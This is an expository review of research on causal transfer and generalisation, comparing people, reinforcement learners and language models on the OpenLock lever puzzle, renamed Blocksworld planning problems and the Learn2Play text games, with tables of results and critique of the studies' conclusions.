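In *Human Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) compared students with a reinforcement-learning agent in OpenLock, a virtual escape room they built for the purpose. Each puzzle has one of two causal structures, so experimenters can move the levers, change the structure, or do both.

The room has a locked door and seven levers around a robot arm. In the full version, four of the levers work and three never move. Each attempt consists of three moves, normally two levers and then the door, and then the room resets. If the player pushes a working lever too early, it doesn't move, but the push still uses up a move. The player has 30 attempts to find all three solutions.

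| Structure | How the lock works | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | L₀ moves freely and unlocks L₁, L₂ and L₃, any of which unlocks the door | L₀ then L₁; L₀ then L₂; L₀ then L₃ |
| Common effect | L₁, L₂ and L₃ move freely, and each unlocks L₀, which unlocks the door | L₁ then L₀; L₂ then L₀; L₃ then L₀ |

A new room with the same structure has its levers in new places, so the upper left lever might be L₀ in one room and useless in the next. Colours kept the same meaning in the original experiment, where working levers were always grey and the others white, but nobody told the players this.

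Seven levers give 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs, three of which are solutions. If a player tries the pairs in random order without repeats, the three solutions divide the 39 failures into four stretches that average 9.75 attempts each. The player therefore needs 10.75 attempts on average to find the first solution, and another 10.75 for each later one. In about 35% of rooms, the player finds all three within 30 attempts. A player who uses only the grey levers has 12 pairs to try and needs 3.25 attempts on average to find the first solution.

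### Students and reinforcement learners

Edmonds and colleagues assigned 240 students to six groups. Two groups played five rooms with four working levers. The other four groups first practised in six easier rooms, with three working levers and two solutions, and then played one room with four working levers. This last room had the same structure as the practice rooms for half of these students and the other structure for the rest.

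Students with matching practice needed fewer attempts, whichever structure the last room had. This is the best evidence that people carry over the structure itself. The students whose practice didn't match had also learned how to work the arm and that only grey levers move, so those lessons can't explain the difference.

The reinforcement learner, DDQN, estimates the future reward of each move. It received the state of the room as 16 binary numbers, so it could not fail by misreading images. It had 300 attempts per room and went through the practice rooms 100 times. When the last room had a common effect structure, agents that had practised on that structure succeeded in 42% of attempts, against 16% for agents that had not. When it had a common cause structure, both groups succeeded in about 30%. Agents that trained only in rooms with four working levers found fewer solutions as training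 went on.

*Theory-based Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tested six learning algorithms with 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the rooms. Three learned to solve rooms from scratch, and the best eventually needed about 10 attempts in common-cause rooms and 25 in common-effect rooms. Practice in the easier rooms then made every agent worse, except an algorithm called A2C in common-cause rooms. A likely reason is that the input listed the levers by position, so a habit such as "push the third lever first" became wrong once the levers had moved.

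### A learner with two theories

Like the students, Edmonds and colleagues' own program learned from one visit to each room, with 30 attempts. It starts by assuming that features such as colour keep their significance from room to room and that the structure stays similar. Its designers call these two general assumptions theories.

The program counts the moves that change something in the room, by the lever's colour, its position, and whether it was pushed or pulled. Suppose there are two colours, each starting with a count of 1, and the next ten changes all involve grey levers. Grey then has 11 of the 12 colour counts. No position gains a lasting advantage, because working levers turn up in every position. When the program enters a new room, it scales the counts down so that they can adapt quickly.

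For the second, it assigns probabilities to a simple chain, a common cause and a common effect, and after each room it favours the patterns closest to the solutions it found. It then combines the two:

p(c | ρ, τ, q) ∝ p(ρ | c) × p(c | τ, q)

Here c is a possible next step, ρ is a change in the room, τ is the list of moves so far in this attempt, and q is the set of solutions already found. The first factor comes from the counts and the second from the structure.

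Suppose the program has found that lever A followed by lever B opens the door. It gives common cause a probability of 0.8 and common effect 0.2. A simplified version of the calculation, using only the new lever's colour, ranks the program's options as follows.

| Next attempt | Structure in which it could work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, then another grey lever | Common cause | 0.8 × 11/12 = 0.73 |
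| Another grey lever, then B | Common effect | 0.2 × 11/12 = 0.18 |
| A, then a white lever | Common cause | 0.8 × 1/12 = 0.07 |

If a sequence of moves changes nothing, the program also discards every hypothesis that includes it.

The program's results resembled the students'. Matching practice clearly helped it in common-effect rooms but made no measurable difference in common-cause rooms, where it had helped people. Like the graph-schema agent in the grid, the program relied heavily on information from its designers. They gave it the list of possible structures, the features worth counting and the assumption that a failed sequence will always fail, none of which the reinforcement learners had. The program also lists every possible hypothesis, which, as Edmonds and colleagues point out, quickly becomes impractical in larger problems.

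### Language models in text and pictures

In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the full version of the task to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They ran each model about 30 times per structure and compared the results with those of the students who had no practice.

In the text version, the model read the position, colour and orientation of every lever, and after each move it read what had changed, if anything. A second version added pictures to this text, and a third replaced the text with pictures. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model found all three solutions, with common cause first and common effect second.

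| Player | Text | Text and pictures | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 67 | 67 / 50 | 39 / 10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 68 / 87 | 87 / 93 | 45 / 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97 / 86 | not tested | not tested |

Students succeeded in 65% of rooms with either structure and used 20.7 attempts on average. With text, Gemini used 9.1 attempts, GPT-5.2 and Claude just under 16, and DeepSeek 19.4. But the students worked from a picture on a screen, with a text window for the number of solutions and attempts left, so the models' closest equivalent is the version with pictures only. In that version, Gemini still did much better than the students, Claude used about as many attempts (21.4), and GPT-5.2 did worse (27.6). In common-effect rooms, GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than blind search without repeats would.

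Xiang and colleagues conclude that pictures interfere with reasoning about the levers because the models can't filter out irrelevant visual detail. Adding pictures to the text did hurt GPT-5.2, which went from 15.8 attempts to 24.1, but Gemini needed only 1.3 more attempts and Claude did no worse. When the models had only pictures, a simpler possible explanation is that they misread them. A model that misses a lever's movement loses the most useful feedback in the game, however well it reasons. The experiment didn't measure how accurately the models read the pictures, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

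Perception also appears to be a weakness in newer models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four variants, which differ in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a group counted only if the model was right on repeated tries at all four variants, their average was 85.8%. Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with questions about text and symbols.

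The 73% is a share of errors on this exam, so it depends on the exam's questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only opening questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, which favours known weaknesses. The best models also solved every group at least once, so their remaining problem is inconsistency. Unreliable perception is a particular handicap in OpenLock, where misreading one lever can lead a player to pursue a wrong solution for several attempts.

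A second error analysis attributes a smaller share of failures to perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles. It attributed 53% to misperceiving what was visible, 41% to faulty inferences about what wasn't visible, such as hidden quantities, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Poor vision is therefore a plausible explanation for GPT-5.2's losses with pictures, although Gemini's perfect record shows that not every model has this weakness in this game. Poor vision can't explain the transfer results, because that experiment used text.

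### Reading about an earlier room

Xiang and colleagues tested transfer by giving each model all three solutions from another room with the same structure, for example "push LOWERLEFT lever, then push UPPERLEFT lever". The models then played a new room with the levers in different positions. The human figures come from the students who had practised in easier rooms with the matching structure.

| Player | Attempts without earlier room | Attempts with earlier room | Change |
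|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | −33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | −19% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | −18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | −10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | +11% |

Only the changes for people and Gemini are statistically significant. Claude's improvement is nearly as large as Gemini's in percentage terms, but its results varied more from run to run.

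People and models also improved at different points. People found their first solution after 4.99 attempts instead of 8.97, while no model found its first solution significantly faster. Gemini and DeepSeek improved on the second solution, which took Gemini 1.13 further attempts instead of 3.30 and DeepSeek 5.57 instead of 7.52. GPT-5.2 and Claude did not improve significantly on either solution. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people apply an abstract structure to a new room immediately, whereas models must first connect it to the room by finding a solution. They call this a fundamental limitation of current models.

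But knowing the structure can help only a little with finding the first solution. Before the first push, every lever is equally likely to be L₀, and each of the 42 pairs has the same chance of opening the door, so the player can only get better at learning from failures. One way to play is to push new levers until one moves, then start every later attempt with that lever and try the others second. Knowing the structure doesn't improve this rule in common-cause rooms, but it helps a little in common-effect rooms, where the second lever must be one that didn't move at first, so the best ones to try are those that have already failed to move. The table gives the average number of attempts a player following this rule needs for a first solution.

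| What the player uses | Common cause | Common effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind search) | 10.75 | 10.75 |
| Which levers move | 3.46 | 4.19 |
| Movement and structure | 3.46 | 3.94 |
| Movement and colour | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Movement, colour and structure | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The structure saves this player at most a quarter of an attempt and colour saves 1.5 to 1.9, whereas people saved four. Much of their gain probably came from other things they had learned during practice: that white levers never move, that pulling is useless, and how to use a failed attempt. The models used only the positions of levers in the earlier room, so they could not learn from it that grey levers are the ones that work.

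This calculation doesn't set a limit for people, who search less systematically. Knowing what kind of lock to expect may help them organise the search. But *Decomposing Human Causal Learning* (Edmonds, Qi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier analysis of the practice rooms, suggests that much of the early gain can be explained without this knowledge. It found that the number of attempts needed to find a first solution fell mainly after the first few rooms, and more steeply than the number needed to find a second. The paper distinguishes learning which features matter from learning the structure, and its model needs both.

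The structure becomes much more useful once a player has found one solution. If A followed by B opens a common-cause lock, A must be L₀, so the player should keep A and replace B. In a common-effect lock, the player should keep B and replace A. One success identifies the roles of both levers, just as one trial settled the meaning of both symbols at the junction. Gemini needed 1.13 attempts to find the second solution, close to the minimum of one, so it seems to have used the structure almost as soon as it could.

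Gemini also had less room to improve at the first solution. Without any information about another room, it found that solution after 4.75 attempts, slightly fewer than people needed after six practice rooms. This doesn't explain the other models' results. Claude took about seven attempts to find a first solution, so it had plenty of room to improve. GPT-5.2 and Claude also didn't gain measurably at the second solution, where the structure should have helped. That is better evidence for Xiang and colleagues' view than the missing gain at the first.

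Xiang and colleagues also argue that the models lack an abstract grasp of causes because the models did better with one structure than the other, whereas people did equally well with both. The students did do about equally well in their first room, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. By their fifth room, however, they needed significantly more attempts with a common effect than with a common cause, as they also did in the transfer test. The reinforcement learners and the program with two theories did worse with common effects too. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the task itself causes the difference. In a common-cause room, a wrong first push has no effect, so the player learns of the mistake immediately, and after the right first push any other grey lever will work. In a common-effect room, three of the four grey levers move at first, but only one lever then unlocks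 the door.

A fairer comparison would let the models play six rooms themselves, as agents in some text games play repeatedly under the same rules, or have people read the solutions instead of practising. It would also include models that had learned the other structure, the control that made the 2018 result with people convincing. Without that control, even Gemini's improvement could partly come from seeing any worked solutions. Four models are also too few to establish a fundamental limitation. Gemini 3 Flash differs sharply from GPT-5.2, and both are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal names as the most reliable model on Kelly and colleagues' exam.

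## Planning problems with the words replaced

In the text version of the lever puzzle, the levers changed places but were still called levers. Other researchers take a planning problem and replace the names of its actions and facts with unrelated words or random letters, while keeping every rule the same.

The usual choice is Blocksworld, a puzzle that planning researchers have used for decades. A robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, holding one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack the block it holds on another, or unstack a block from the one below. It can't take a block that has another on top of it. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The *predicates*, which are the facts that describe a situation, also get new names.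 For example, "clear", which means that a block has nothing on top of it, becomes "province".

### One problem in two wordings

Here is a problem with three blocks, and its shortest plan, in both versions.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A | C craves A |
| | A and B are on the table | planet A, planet B |
| | B and C are clear | province B, province C |
| | The hand is empty | harmony |
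| Goal | A on C, B on A | A craves C, B craves A |
| Step 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| Step 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| Step 3 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| Step 4 | Stack A on C | Overcome A from C |
| Step 5 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| Step 6 | Stack B on A | Overcome B from A |

This is a relabelling, but an easier one than the triangle at the junction, because the problem comes with its rules written in the new words. An object can be attacked only if it has "province" and "planet" and there is "harmony". Attacking it removes all three and gives the object "pain", the new word for being held. The other three actions have rules of the same kind.

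These rules are enough to recover the old meanings. Harmony is the only fact that isn't about an object, so it must mean that the hand is empty. Attack and feast both end harmony, so they are the two ways of taking a block, and feast is the one that involves a second block. The four action words and five fact words can be matched to their meanings in 2,880 ways (24 × 120), and only one fits the rules. Unlike the robot at the junction, an agent that reads the Mystery rules doesn't have to guess on its first attempt, so failing that attempt does count against it.

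An agent doesn't need the old meanings to solve these problems. Three blocks allow only 22 different situations, counting those in which the hand holds a block, and five blocks allow 866. Whatever the blocks and actions are called, a program can list every situation it can reach in one step, then in two, and continue until it finds the goal.

### From one solved problem to 231

Early language models almost always failed when the words were replaced. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems in the original wording, one of 600 in the Mystery wording, and none when the new names were random strings. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark that includes these tests, attributes GPT-4's success on the original problems to pattern matching, since reasoning should still have worked after the words changed.

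Training on planning problems did not fix this. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model that was trained to write plans but solved none of the renamed problems. It tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions, which the renamed problems never mention. Something in the text had apparently prompted the model to plan as it would in Blocksworld, but it had not matched the new words to the original actions.

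Scores rose with *reasoning models*, which are trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems in the original wording, 52.8% in the Mystery wording and 37.3% with the words replaced by random strings.

Those problems had at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used a much harder test, with 45 new tasks in each of eight domains. The domains include Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, the box-pushing game Sokoban and a lift that must deliver its passengers. Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, and had one attempt without tools. A program checked every step of its plan. In a second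 round, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects.

| Solver | Standard names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

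Scorpion Maidu won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition. As with any conventional planner, the names used in a task don't affect how it solves the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu when the tasks used standard names, and almost as many when random strings replaced those names.

Planning skill and robustness to renaming are partly separate. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well with standard names, but after the renaming DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 19 fewer.

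A model could also do well by recognising an old problem behind the new names. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, but never the other four. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid with things to push. The table compares the two groups.

| Domains | Standard names | Random strings |
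|---|---|---|
| Recognised (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport) | 104 | 97 |
| Not recognised (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner) | 141 | 134 |

The model lost seven tasks in each group. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, it should have lost many more tasks where it recognised nothing. There it lost four tasks in one domain and one in each of the others. However, differences of a few tasks are within the noise. With one attempt per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks after the renaming than before, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks.

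Recognising a known structure behind unfamiliar symbols counts as generalisation in the sense used here. The graph-schema agent did the same when it identified a redecorated room. But a model that recognises Sokoban may draw on remembered strategies for Sokoban, in which case its score is weak evidence of how well it plans under rules it has never met.

### Renaming by degrees

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a growing share of the predicate and action names with meaningless strings. The shortest plan for each problem stayed the same.

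| Share of names replaced | Problems solved (of 40) | Success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The model's performance seems to decline gradually, with no sudden drop at a particular threshold. With only 40 problems, though, the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Even the first and last intervals overlap slightly, although comparing each problem under both wordings would be more sensitive than comparing separate intervals.

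The 40% solve rate with every name replaced is far higher than GPT-4's, but the problems were easier. Debnath and colleagues kept only problems that a simple search could solve within 12 steps, and half of the pool they drew on needed four steps or fewer.

They attribute the whole decline to the model's difficulty in interpreting the words, but some of it may come from copying errors. The additional failures were plans with malformed actions or actions that the rules did not allow at that point. A model that miscopies a random string produces a malformed action even if it has understood the problem.

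### Misleading words and meaningless ones

Which replacement words are used can matter more than whether the words are replaced at all. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, wrote 300 four-block puzzles in many vocabularies and gave them to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 96% of the puzzles with the ordinary words and from 5% to nearly 50% with the new ones, depending on the vocabulary and excluding one that it recognised. The table shows a selection of the results.

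| Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plant | harvest | nurture | prune | 5% |
| open | close | connect | disconnect | 5% |
| release | grasp | separate | combine | 7% |
| prosecute | acquit | testify | appeal | 14% |
| chop | serve | season | taste | 27% |
| flixate | grample | chonder | sprill | 29% |
| attack | succumb | overcome | feast | 33% |
| illuminate | silence | distill | divest | 47% |
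| tltezi | jchntg | deesdu | xavirm | 65% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that words which belong together, such as those for gardening or a trial, make it harder for the model to set aside their usual meanings. The pattern is loose, since cooking is as coherent a subject as gardening, yet the cooking words did about as well as nonsense. Several of the worst vocabularies also reverse the usual meanings, like the junction after red and green have traded places. "Release" stands for picking up and "grasp" for putting down, and "plant" stands for picking up although planting something is closer to putting it down. But reversal can't be the full explanation either, because "connect" and "disconnect" suit stacking and unstacking well, and that set was among the worst. The names of the facts also changed between vocabularies, which makes it hard to attribute the results to any one word.

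The last row shows the vocabulary that QwQ-32B recognised. The model explicitly identified these problems as Blocksworld and used only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning (a *token* is a word or part of a word) instead of 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that a version of this test was in the model's training data, and they excluded this vocabulary from further analysis.

Random strings are therefore a mild test. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) looked for the hardest names by training a small language model to invent them, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it when a planning model failed on the renamed problem. A conventional solver confirmed that each problem was still solvable. The table gives DeepSeek-R1's success rates in Blocksworld and in two simple grid worlds, one where the agent must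 reach an object and one where it must fetch a key and unlock a door.

| Task | Original names | Random English words | Names chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Go to the object | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |

The misleading names also reduced o4-mini's success at unlocking the door, from 93% to 16%, though the model comes from another company. No ordinary user would choose such names, but the result shows that a modest loss under random renaming, such as DeepSeek-R1's ten-point drop on the same task, doesn't limit how much a model can lose under another renaming.

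In a further experiment, Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to infer what each strange name meant from its role in the rules. It recovered most of the meanings in the object task, including in vocabularies where it had failed before. When they rewrote the problems using the model's translations, it solved most of them. So the model could work out the meanings and could plan, but often failed when it had to do both at once. Many people would write a small glossary before starting, without being asked.

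### Inside QwQ-32B

Scores can't show whether a model forms an internal vector that stands for "pick up" whatever the action is called, similar to the roles that ESBN's controller wrote into its memory for unfamiliar shapes. Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for such vectors inside QwQ-32B.

A language model turns each token into a vector and revises it in layer after layer, taking the preceding text into account. The researchers stopped at regular points in the model's reasoning and collected the vectors for every mention of an action, such as "attack", in the preceding 100 tokens. They averaged these over many puzzles. The result, r(a, N), represents action a in vocabulary N at one layer and one moment. They then subtracted the average over the four actions of the same vocabulary:

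r̃(a, N) = r(a, N) − average of r(a′, N) over all actions a′

This removes whatever the four words have in common. Suppose vectors had two components, and there were only two actions. If "attack" is (5, 2) and "succumb" is (5, 0), their average is (5, 1), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). If "illuminate" is (1, 5) and "silence" is (1, 3), the same step again leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The original vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" are far apart, but the centred ones are identical, as they should be if both words have come to mean "pick up". Finally, the researchers averaged the centred vectors for each action over all the vocabularies, which should cancel what remains of the individual words:

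r̄(a) = average of r̃(a, N) over all vocabularies N

Early in the reasoning, the vectors for the same action in different vocabularies had little in common. They grew more alike until about 7,000 tokens in, roughly when the model stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into sequences. Vectors for different actions became less alike. The shared vectors also came to resemble those from ordinary Blocksworld problems.

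This convergence doesn't require reasoning training. When the researchers fed QwQ-32B's written reasoning to the model it was built from, which had no such training, the vectors also converged, though a little more slowly. The reasoning model's advantage seems to be that it writes text long enough for the vectors to converge.

Convergence alone could be a by-product. Any word that keeps turning up in the same kinds of sentence may acquire a similar vector, whether or not the model uses it to plan. To find out, Kharlapenko and colleagues intervened. They took the first 2,500 tokens of the model's reasoning on 100 other puzzles. At every mention of an action or predicate in the last 1,000 of those tokens, they replaced the internal vector h with

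h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

and rescaled it to its old length. Here v was the refined vector for that action or predicate, taken from successful solutions at the 7,000-token mark. The model then continued from there, with an early dose of a representation that it would normally have reached much later.

Inserting the shared vectors raised accuracy slightly, by an average of 1.8 percentage points over 14 vocabularies at layer 20 and 1.4 points at layer 40. At layer 20, vectors from the same vocabulary raised accuracy by 1.6 points, while random vectors of the same size gave no gain. Accuracy on the original Mystery wording rose by up to 11 points, but that figure comes from the best of four layers.

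The experiment provides weak evidence that these vectors causally influence whether the model finds a plan. All eight averages for refined vectors were positive, but only three passed the usual 5% threshold, and none would pass after correcting for eight tests. The effect is also small. Average accuracy in these vocabularies was about 25%, some 70 points below ordinary Blocksworld, and the best intervention recovered less than two of those points.

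Two other interventions support the same conclusion. Subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting vectors that belonged to the wrong actions. Replacing the model's vectors with the shared ones worked better than replacing them with shuffled ones. But the model still solved a reasonable share of puzzles when every action received the same vector, so it must have other ways to tell the actions apart. In a smaller exploratory test, inserting the wrong actions' vectors in the later layers helped about as much as inserting the right ones. The results at layer 20 are therefore more convincing, because wrong vectors tended to do harm there.

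### The price of longer reasoning

If a model settles on the words' meanings only after thousands of tokens, letting it reason for longer might help. QwQ-32B wrote about 3,600 tokens per ordinary puzzle and 16,200 per Mystery puzzle, and solved about a third of the Mystery puzzles. An ordinary model of the same size and family wrote about 1,500 tokens and solved none. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1-preview's average time per problem rose from 40 seconds to 111 when random strings replaced the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned for much longer on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

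A model doesn't always take extra time or check its work when it needs to. In Obadinma and Zhu's object task, DeepSeek-R1 used self-correcting words such as "wait" about 61 times per problem with the original names. With the misleading vocabularies it failed on most consistently, it used them about four times per problem and gave shorter answers than usual.

An outside checker can catch errors in a plan that the model itself doesn't question. In *EvoPlan* (2026), Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues had a language model propose a plan, and a checking program then named the first action that failed and the condition it violated. The model used this feedback to revise its plan. On one Mystery problem, the checker reported that the model had attacked a block when there was no harmony, and the fourth version of the plan was correct. With this loop, Qwen3-32B solved 74% of the Mystery problems,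 and Gemma 4 31B solved all of them. GPT-4o and two other models solved at most 1% when they wrote their plans directly, but they are also older, so the loop doesn't account for the whole difference.

In the loop, Qwen3-32B used about 16,900 tokens per Mystery problem, six times as many as in ordinary Blocksworld. The loop also needs a checker with the rules written in a formal language. Anyone who has those rules can give them to a planning program, which solved all of these problems without a language model.

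### Translating for a planner that ignores names

Conventional planners are fast and unaffected by names. The widely used planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems of the o1 test in about a quarter of a second each, whichever words the problems used. The planners in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Problem size is what limits planners. Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 of the 360 tasks under either set of names.

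But a planner needs its problem in a formal language, and people usually describe problems in sentences. The second remedy is therefore to have a language model translate the description and leave the planning to the program. For "attack", the translation might be:

```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (province ?x) (planet ?x) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?x) (not (province ?x))
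               (not (planet ?x)) (not (harmony))))
```

The translator doesn't need to know what "attacking" stands for, as long as it copies each word into the right slot and uses it consistently. Consistent with this, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* that performance on the Mystery wording dropped sharply with direct planning but was largely maintained with translation.

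However, when they added a single sentence to each problem, such as a rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one next, success in the Mystery wording fell by two thirds or more for all four models they tested. The formal description has no standard place for such a rule, so the translator has to invent a new fact, for example "the red block has just moved", and work it into the conditions of every action. This requires understanding what the actions do. Missing or incorrect predicates were among the most common errors.

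Misleading names can also cause errors when a model translates a problem into code for a solver, a method Obadinma and Zhu tested. With DeepSeek-R1, the method's success rate at unlocking the door fell from 98% with the original names to 93% with random words and 3% with misleading names, which is worse than planning directly. The model may write a word's ordinary meaning into the code instead of the stated rule, an error the solver can't detect because it solves whatever problem it receives.

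A planner that ignores the meaning of names can fail when a problem's rules and goal use different names for the same thing. Nukapotula and colleagues included problems whose rules used the new words while the goal used the old ones, so the planner had to achieve "on" with actions that produced only "craves". Fast Downward solved none of them because it treated "on" and "craves" as two different facts. A language model, asked once which words correspond, supplied the missing binding, and the repair loop then solved 98% to 100% of these problems. The language model has the opposite weakness, since it works best when a familiar word gives it something to guess from.

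### People also depend on meaning

People rely on familiar meanings too, so it may seem unfair to hold this weakness against language models. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people do so in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then redrew it in several ways without changing the layout, the rules or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

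| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn as misleading things, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder in a different texture | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these cues removed | about 20 | about 40 |

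In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. With all the cues removed, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. Several said they could finish only by memorising the level.

The objection is therefore sound, within limits. People do much worse when familiar cues disappear, and misleading cues hurt them more than blank ones, as with "grasp" and "release". Hiding which things were objects, or making similar platforms look different, slowed players more than disguising what the objects were, so some of the most valuable cues did not depend on meaning.

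Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a simpler game. Most of the redrawings made no difference to it, though it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. This doesn't make the agent more robust than a person, because it learned every version from scratch and had no prior knowledge that the new pictures could disrupt. It needed about four million actions to learn even the original version, which people finished in about 3,000.

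The comparison with Mystery Blocksworld is loose, because the players had no rules to read. They could learn what a red block did only by touching it, and they spent much of their extra time learning such things. Someone who reads the Mystery rules can work out the whole solution before making a move. A closer comparison would give people those rules, a pencil and as much time as they wanted, and count how many reached a correct plan.

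## Text games that keep their rules while characters and layouts change

The Mystery problems come with written rules. In other tasks, an agent often has to discover the rules by acting, then recognise them when the people and places are new. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built the 20 text games in *Learn2Play Bench* to test this. In one, SynergyCorp, an employee wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. The player receives a goal, a description of the situation and a list of permitted actions, but no rules.

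### Why the rules had to be new

If a language model does better at a well-known game on its second attempt, it may have learned from the first. The first attempt may instead have led it to recall a guide to the game from its training data, much as QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld behind one set of nonsense names. Li and colleagues therefore wrote rules that they had not found in existing games, including some that contradict common sense. *DiG-bench* (2026) similarly gives people and agents no information about how its games work.

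An agent plays each game for several episodes in a row. The model's weights never change, so the agent can improve only by using what its software carries over from earlier episodes. Li and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 without memory of earlier episodes, and its scores did not rise. This is good evidence that the gains of agents with memory came from experience.

However, some of the games are more familiar than others. Without memory, Opus 5 averaged 15 points out of 100 in SynergyCorp but 90 in Lost and Found, where a clerk must work out who owns a lost item without giving away its details. Ordinary good judgement seems to be nearly enough in Lost and Found, which leaves little to learn.

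### New menus, guests and machines

Ten of the games repeat the same situation in every episode. The other ten are *re-shuffled*, so each episode is a new instance with the same underlying rule.

| Re-shuffled game | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | The king's taste in food | The menus |
| SynergyCorp | Which objects on a boss's desk go with which preferred actions | The bosses |
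| Haunted Inn | Which combinations of guests and rooms cause a haunting | The guests |
| Plague | How the disease spreads | Who carries it |
| Model Auditor | The kinds of mechanism inside a machine | The machine |

To measure the effect of the changes, Li and colleagues created a control version of each re-shuffled game, in which the first instance repeats for ten episodes.

Few of these changes affect only the surface. A new menu puts the right dish in a different place, like moving the target object in a robot test. In Model Auditor, even the effects of the player's actions change, and only the method of investigating a machine carries over. An agent that learns more slowly in a re-shuffled game may therefore have failed to recognise the old rule, or it may have recognised the rule but found the new problem harder.

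### The learning slope

Li and colleagues convert each score to a percentage of a reference score, usually the highest possible. They average the three trials at each episode and fit a straight line to the results. The *learning slope* is the steepness of this line, in points per episode:

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

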